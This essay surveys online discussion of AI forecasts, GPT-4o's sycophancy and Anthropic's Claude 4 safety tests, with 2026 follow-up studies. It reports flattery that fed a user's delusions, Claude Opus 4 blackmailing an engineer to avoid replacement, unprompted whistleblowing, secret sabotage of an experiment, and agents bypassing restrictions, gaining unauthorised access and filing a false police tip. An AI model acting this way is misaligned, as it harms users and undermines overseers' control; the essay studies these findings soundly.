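Commenters disagreed about whether the AI race was inevitable. "If we don't do it, someone else will," wrote amelius. Achierius replied that this was historically false, since companies such as Google had held research back and investors were not pouring in billions before OpenAI made the field a race. Achierius argued that OpenAI and later Anthropic had a choice, and that the one they made deprived the world of years of preparation. Pixl97 thought faster chips would have produced the same result within a year or two, and that only regulation could prevent someone from going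 ahead.

HeatrayEnjoyer listed technologies that countries had agreed to restrain, including human cloning and bioweapons, and argued that AI would be easier to control because nobody can dig advanced chips out of the ground. Amodei relied on the same fact when he called for export controls. But AI offers far more money and military power than human cloning does, so the incentive to cheat is much larger. The examples show that "someone else will" isn't always true, though they don't show that a pause on AI would hold.

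Some users doubted that people could control a superintelligence, no matter who built it first. One asked how humans expect to control something far smarter than themselves, and guessed that they might be kept around like dogs, but not in charge. Another was confident that people would always have the power switch. AI 2027 partly answers the power switch argument, because the company and government in its scenario have reasons to leave the AI on long after they should be worried. Kmeisthax objected that even in the slowdown ending, where the AI doesn't seize power, a handful of people control it, and "humans are very, very good at coups". Kmeisthax suggested giving everyone a copy of a safe model. That proposal returns to the argument over open weights, and it depends on first knowing how to make a model safe.

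### Predictions that can now be checked

Ahofmann ended their first comment by predicting that AGI would not happen and that language models would get "slightly, or quite a bit better", adding "See you in two years". The two years end on 3 April 2027, and the AGI prediction is still open.

The forecast about coding has gone badly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long a task can be, in skilled-human time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, gives a figure of up to 27 hours for the best public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one about every four months, and METR found that the recent pace was faster, at one every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the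 newer tasks are different and harder. They also have checkable answers, so they don't fully test ahofmann's complaint that AI code is hard to maintain. But models that often complete tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days are far more capable than the ones that needed several attempts at a chart, and they arrived in well under five years.

When mitthrowaway2 asked which intellectual tasks AI would still be incapable of by 2027, kubb listed writing a compelling novel, building a software system that solves a real-world problem, operating heavy machinery, making a sprite sheet (a set of matching images for animating a game character) or 3D models, designing a building, and teaching.

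METR's results show that kubb was wrong about the software item. The items on sprite sheets and 3D models were doubtful from the start. Cheevly said people had been making consistent sprite sheets with AI since 2023, and lumenwrites linked to examples of Claude building 3D models. AI can do both, although a game studio might still reject much of the output.

The other claims remain unsettled. After pixl97 described bulldozers that cut down a hill largely by themselves while a person supervised, kubb narrowed the machinery claim to operating an excavator while building a stretch of road. The threads contain no evidence that settles the narrower claim. Lumenwrites was already learning from AI every day, but kubb's test was whether it could replace a teacher, which is much harder. Kubb also didn't say who would judge whether a novel was compelling. Mitthrowaway2 had foreseen this problem and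 asked another user, whose whole prediction was "programming", for something everyone could agree on in 2027.

Many others underestimated AI progress, as these users did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

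Todd's results are a problem for both sides of the argument about credentials. Superforecasters did badly over 18 months, though even Bjorkbat had been willing to trust them for up to two years. But company leaders, who have the most obvious interest in hype, made more accurate forecasts than the outsiders.

### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors first became more cautious. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts noted that this average relied heavily on benchmarks and data centres. The authors estimated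 that the speed-up AI gave programmers was only 17% of what they had predicted. The companies' revenue, however, later rose above the scenario's figure.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it slightly earlier again and conceded "huge weaknesses" in their old method, which relied on METR's task lengths. Nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. The three now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

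The largest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI a 35 to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

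Their main evidence was a separate METR report of 5 November on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data. It estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. By that measure, progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Under the forecasters' own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

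PollardsRho left out this feedback. There is now some evidence of it, but it all comes from one company and is weaker than the revised dates might suggest. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how hard the tests were assumed to be. METR described the 80% as a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute.

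Still, people outside the project also changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, though the same round-up has a section on the many sceptics. In June 2025, mitthrowaway2, who was worried about AI but unconvinced by the scenario, feared that 2028 would arrive uneventfully and the scenario's defenders would point to the long tails of their forecasts. The authors have now given up most of that defence, because they all expect the scenario to happen in 2027, which was previously only their most likely year.

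## Flattery in GPT-4o and blackmail in the Claude 4 tests

The *AI 2027* thread was mostly about systems that nobody had built. Hacker News users got a real misbehaving model to argue about three weeks after the scenario appeared, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and another in May, when Anthropic released Claude 4. GPT-4o's problem was *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

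### How OpenAI trained GPT-4o to flatter

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the decision to release.

In the last stage of training, the model answers many prompts. OpenAI rates each answer with several reward signals, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

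For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9 (these numbers are invented). If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins, 7.7 to 7.2. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins, 7.6 to 7.1, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody at the company asked for it.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI looked at their ratings and habits. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. Like the new reward, the A/B tests relied heavily on users' approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would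 do well on them.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day.

### An acquaintance in psychosis

In the thread about the first post, saved on frontpage, thethethethe described an acquaintance who was having a psychotic break and talking to ChatGPT a lot. Thethethethe had seen the chats and believed the model was reinforcing the person's delusions, even after the rollback. Nobody else in the thread could check this. But thethethethe also argued that AI safety involved much more than keeping bomb instructions from people. OpenAI's second post supports that argument, because it shows that the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious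 users.

Siffin replied that people who are that ill will find validation anywhere, even in the shape of the light around a street lamp. Thethethethe answered that many people in psychosis never reach that stage, especially if they get help, and that a street lamp doesn't agree with everything they say at any hour. Thethethethe had the better argument, because siffin was describing severe illness and the worry was about people whose illness was still developing.

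Voidspark disputed a different piece of evidence, a screenshot of ChatGPT encouraging someone who had stopped taking antipsychotic medication. Voidspark pointed out that in the full conversation the model eventually told the user to stop and call 911. Thethethethe, who had also read the full conversation, said the model began by calling the experience "really powerful and important", though it also advised caution. It changed course only after the user asked why it hadn't suggested talking to a doctor, which someone in a psychotic break is unlikely to ask.

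Voidspark also thought there would always be an edge case among hundreds of millions of users. That is true, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, so a harm that affected only one in 100,000 of them (a hypothetical rate) would still affect 5,000 people.

Users disagreed about what the model should have done. Bowsamic wanted it to refuse to advise on stopping medication. Teever asked whether it should also refuse to help with a stubbed toe or a burn. Jslpc, who takes medicine for epileptic seizures, reported that ChatGPT praised their courage when they confidently said they were stopping it. Jslpc's distinction seems right, since a model can explain how to treat a burn without congratulating someone on a decision that could kill them.

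Since 2025, people suing OpenAI have claimed that ChatGPT fed users' delusions. These allegations don't confirm thethethethe's story or show how common such cases are.

### Whether better incentives or a better prompt would help

Derektank hoped that AI companies would treat users better than Facebook had, because subscribers pay for the product, whereas Facebook's customers are advertisers. Krackers expected a company that depends on subscriptions to encourage a long-term bond with the model and make it hard to leave. Both views are plausible, since a subscription removes the advertiser but still rewards the company for keeping a customer who would be better off cancelling. Nialv7 added that GPT-4o was the model people could use for free, so many of its users weren't paying anyway.

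OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Esafak welcomed this as a change from chasing quick approval. Im3w1l thought it sounded like training the model to retain users, which could have bad effects of its own. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would detect flattery that people enjoy for a day and then tire of, as SeanAnderson did, but not flattery that keeps someone happy for months by confirming their delusions. More usefully, OpenAI promised in its second post to test for sycophancy before release and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

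Minimaxir noted that one of OpenAI's fixes was just to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". TZubiri was sceptical of fixing only the visible part of a problem. OpenAI replaced the model within days, so the new prompt was mainly a stopgap. But TZubiri was right about prompts in general, because developers who build on a model often write their own system prompt, and a correction made only in ChatGPT's prompt doesn't reach their users.

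### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the blackmail test. Testers asked Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two Claude 4 models, to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

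Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable but with the same values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them.

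In other tests, the model encountered wrongdoing by its users. At a simulated drug company, Claude Opus 4 found evidence of falsified trial data and emailed regulators, copying in a news organisation. Its system prompt had included the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values". Anthropic thought such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but warned that the model could act on incomplete or misleading information.

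The outside testers at Apollo Research were more alarmed and had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily, as samizdis pointed out in gman83's small thread *Claude Opus 4 turns to blackmail*. Anthropic blamed this largely on the early version's willingness to obey harmful system prompts, which it then trained the model to resist. Anthropic believed the final model was no worse than its rivals in such scenarios, but had no Apollo test results for that version.

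### What 84% means

In a thread about a news story on the blackmail test, also on frontpage, potholereseller complained that the article gave no evidence for its claim that the model "often" attempted blackmail. Dougsan supplied the figure of 84%. That settles how often it happened in the scenario, but the risk in ordinary use also depends on how often a similar situation arises:

chance of blackmail per task = chance of the situation × chance of blackmail in that situation

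Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies give the model a billion office tasks a year, and one in 10 million involves a plan to replace the model, a damaging secret and no way to prevent the replacement except blackmail. That makes 100 such situations a year. If the model attempts blackmail in 84% of them, it makes 84 attempts, or about one for every 12 million tasks. If the situation is 100 times rarer, the expected number falls to less than one a year. Nobody knew the real frequency, and it matters far more than whether the model attempts blackmail 84% of the time or 60%.

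So Anthropic could report the 84% and also describe extreme actions by the final model as "rare and difficult to elicit". Oersted doubted that a real company would leave the threat and the secret next to each other, as they were in the test. But people can create that situation deliberately. When seunosewa assumed that ziofill wouldn't prompt a model to do harm, ziofill asked whether seunosewa would bet that nobody would.

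### Whether the testers told it to

Weird-eye-issue said the model had used blackmail because its prompt and tools allowed it to and told it to. Comp_throw7 replied that it was not told to, and glenstein posted the passage from the system card. Comp_throw7 was literally right, since the prompt never mentions blackmail. But ranguna's description, that the testers had guided the model without explicitly telling it, is the most accurate. The testers chose what the model would read and what it should think about, and they left it few options.

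A month later, Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in similar scenarios (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). The models could send emails and read sensitive information, and were given only harmless business goals. The highest blackmail rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The scenarios were still contrived, but the behaviour did not depend on a harmful instruction and was not unique to Claude.

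### Whether it was only role-play

Ivape compared the test to grinning at a child or a dog and making claws with both hands. The child or dog knows a game has started and joins in. According to this *role-play objection*, a model that behaves badly in a test is only continuing the story the testers wrote for it. Jerf made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that a language model continues whatever text it is given and that the emails look like the opening of a story about an evil AI. Once the model starts playing that part, Jerf argued, its own earlier answers help keep it in the role. Padolsey expected small changes in wording to produce very different results and thought Anthropic was reckless to publish something so easy to misread.

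The system card has some evidence for this account. Anthropic accidentally trained an early version on about 150,000 transcripts from one of its experiments, in which a fictional chicken company influences how a model is trained. This version sometimes behaved as if the story were true and mentioned the company by name. Some of what it had learned about how an AI behaves clearly came from text it was trained on.

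Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues later found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that ivape and jerf had been largely right about the cause. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that when the model met a dilemma while working as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the text it had learned from. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse if the testers gave it a name other than Claude. This also supports padolsey's view, since a different name shouldn't much affect a model with firm principles.

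Ziofill asked whether it matters that a model is role-playing if it takes real harmful actions. In the *Claude 4 System Card* (2025) thread, rorytbyrne argued that whether the behaviour comes from science fiction or is "just autocomplete of the training data", it limits how people can use models as agents. Angusturner added that a model able to carry out its threat would be really bad news. Jerf agreed about the danger, arguing that a model that can play an evil AI is indistinguishable from an evil AI once it has access to real systems, and that nobody should give such models that access.

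This reply answers the claim that role-play makes the result harmless. The cause still matters, because knowing it can help predict where the behaviour will appear and how to reduce it. Nullc proposed removing thrillers and depictions of evil AIs from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues did nearly the opposite. They added documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories in which AIs behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

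They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like the tests, with examples of an AI declining to misbehave. That only reduced bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and also improved the model's results on a separate audit.

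Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026). Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios.

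In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulations and found some. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly disabled part of it in 11 of 20 runs. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs. If it had sabotaged the experiment only because it recognised a test, the sabotage should have been concentrated in those 12. The sabotage occurred in 7 of them and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is small, but 20 runs are too few to rule out an effect. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

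### Publicity and loaded words

Wavemode thought Anthropic was advertising its model as so intelligent that it was dangerous. Grues-dinner suspected that the company wanted strict regulation and hoped to write the rules itself. Users had raised the same objection of self-interest to Amodei's essay on chips. NooneAtAll3 asked whether a story about blackmail wasn't the exact opposite of hype, since it could cost the company funding.

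Neither side had evidence about Anthropic's motives, but the document doesn't seem like an attempt to frighten people. It explains that the testers removed the model's other options and concludes that the concerns don't amount to "a major new risk". A headline such as "Claude Opus 4 turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline" omits both points. The later study of 16 models doesn't establish the company's motives either, because Anthropic ran it and has an interest in showing that its competitors' models misbehave too.

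Willison (2025), in *System Card*, the blog post that started the thread, had recommended the system card as enjoyable hard science fiction. Lsy found it discouraging that researchers invented science fiction scenarios and described the results in words that made a program sound like a person. The system card does refer to what the model "believes" and to its "strong preference". Such words can mislead people about consciousness, but the main finding can be stated without them. Given these emails and instructions, the program wrote a threat in 84% of runs. Lsy went too far in describing this as emails going in and coming back out, because the threat was not in the emails it was given.

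### Beyond the simulations

Events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss bad behaviour in tests as limited to fictional scenarios. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

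Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases on real websites. Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, got around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and described most of them as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The objection that the model was role-playing an evil AI fits these cases poorly, because a model can get past a paywall just to finish a job.

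If a model might contact the police when told to take initiative, huksley asked in the system card thread, what would stop it from hallucinating a reason to do so during an innocent task? A case from July bears on this question. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

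The innocent instruction and the false report match huksley's fear, but the model was completing an example task and had not mistaken a user for a criminal. A simulation by Lynch and colleagues is closer to that part of the fear. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working on a company founder's laptop, found signs of fraud and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. No one had asked the model to report the fraud, but the evidence was real within the story rather than hallucinated.

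Huksley also noted that Cursor, a popular code editor, ran a model's commands with all of the user's privileges. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the October cases in part by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations.
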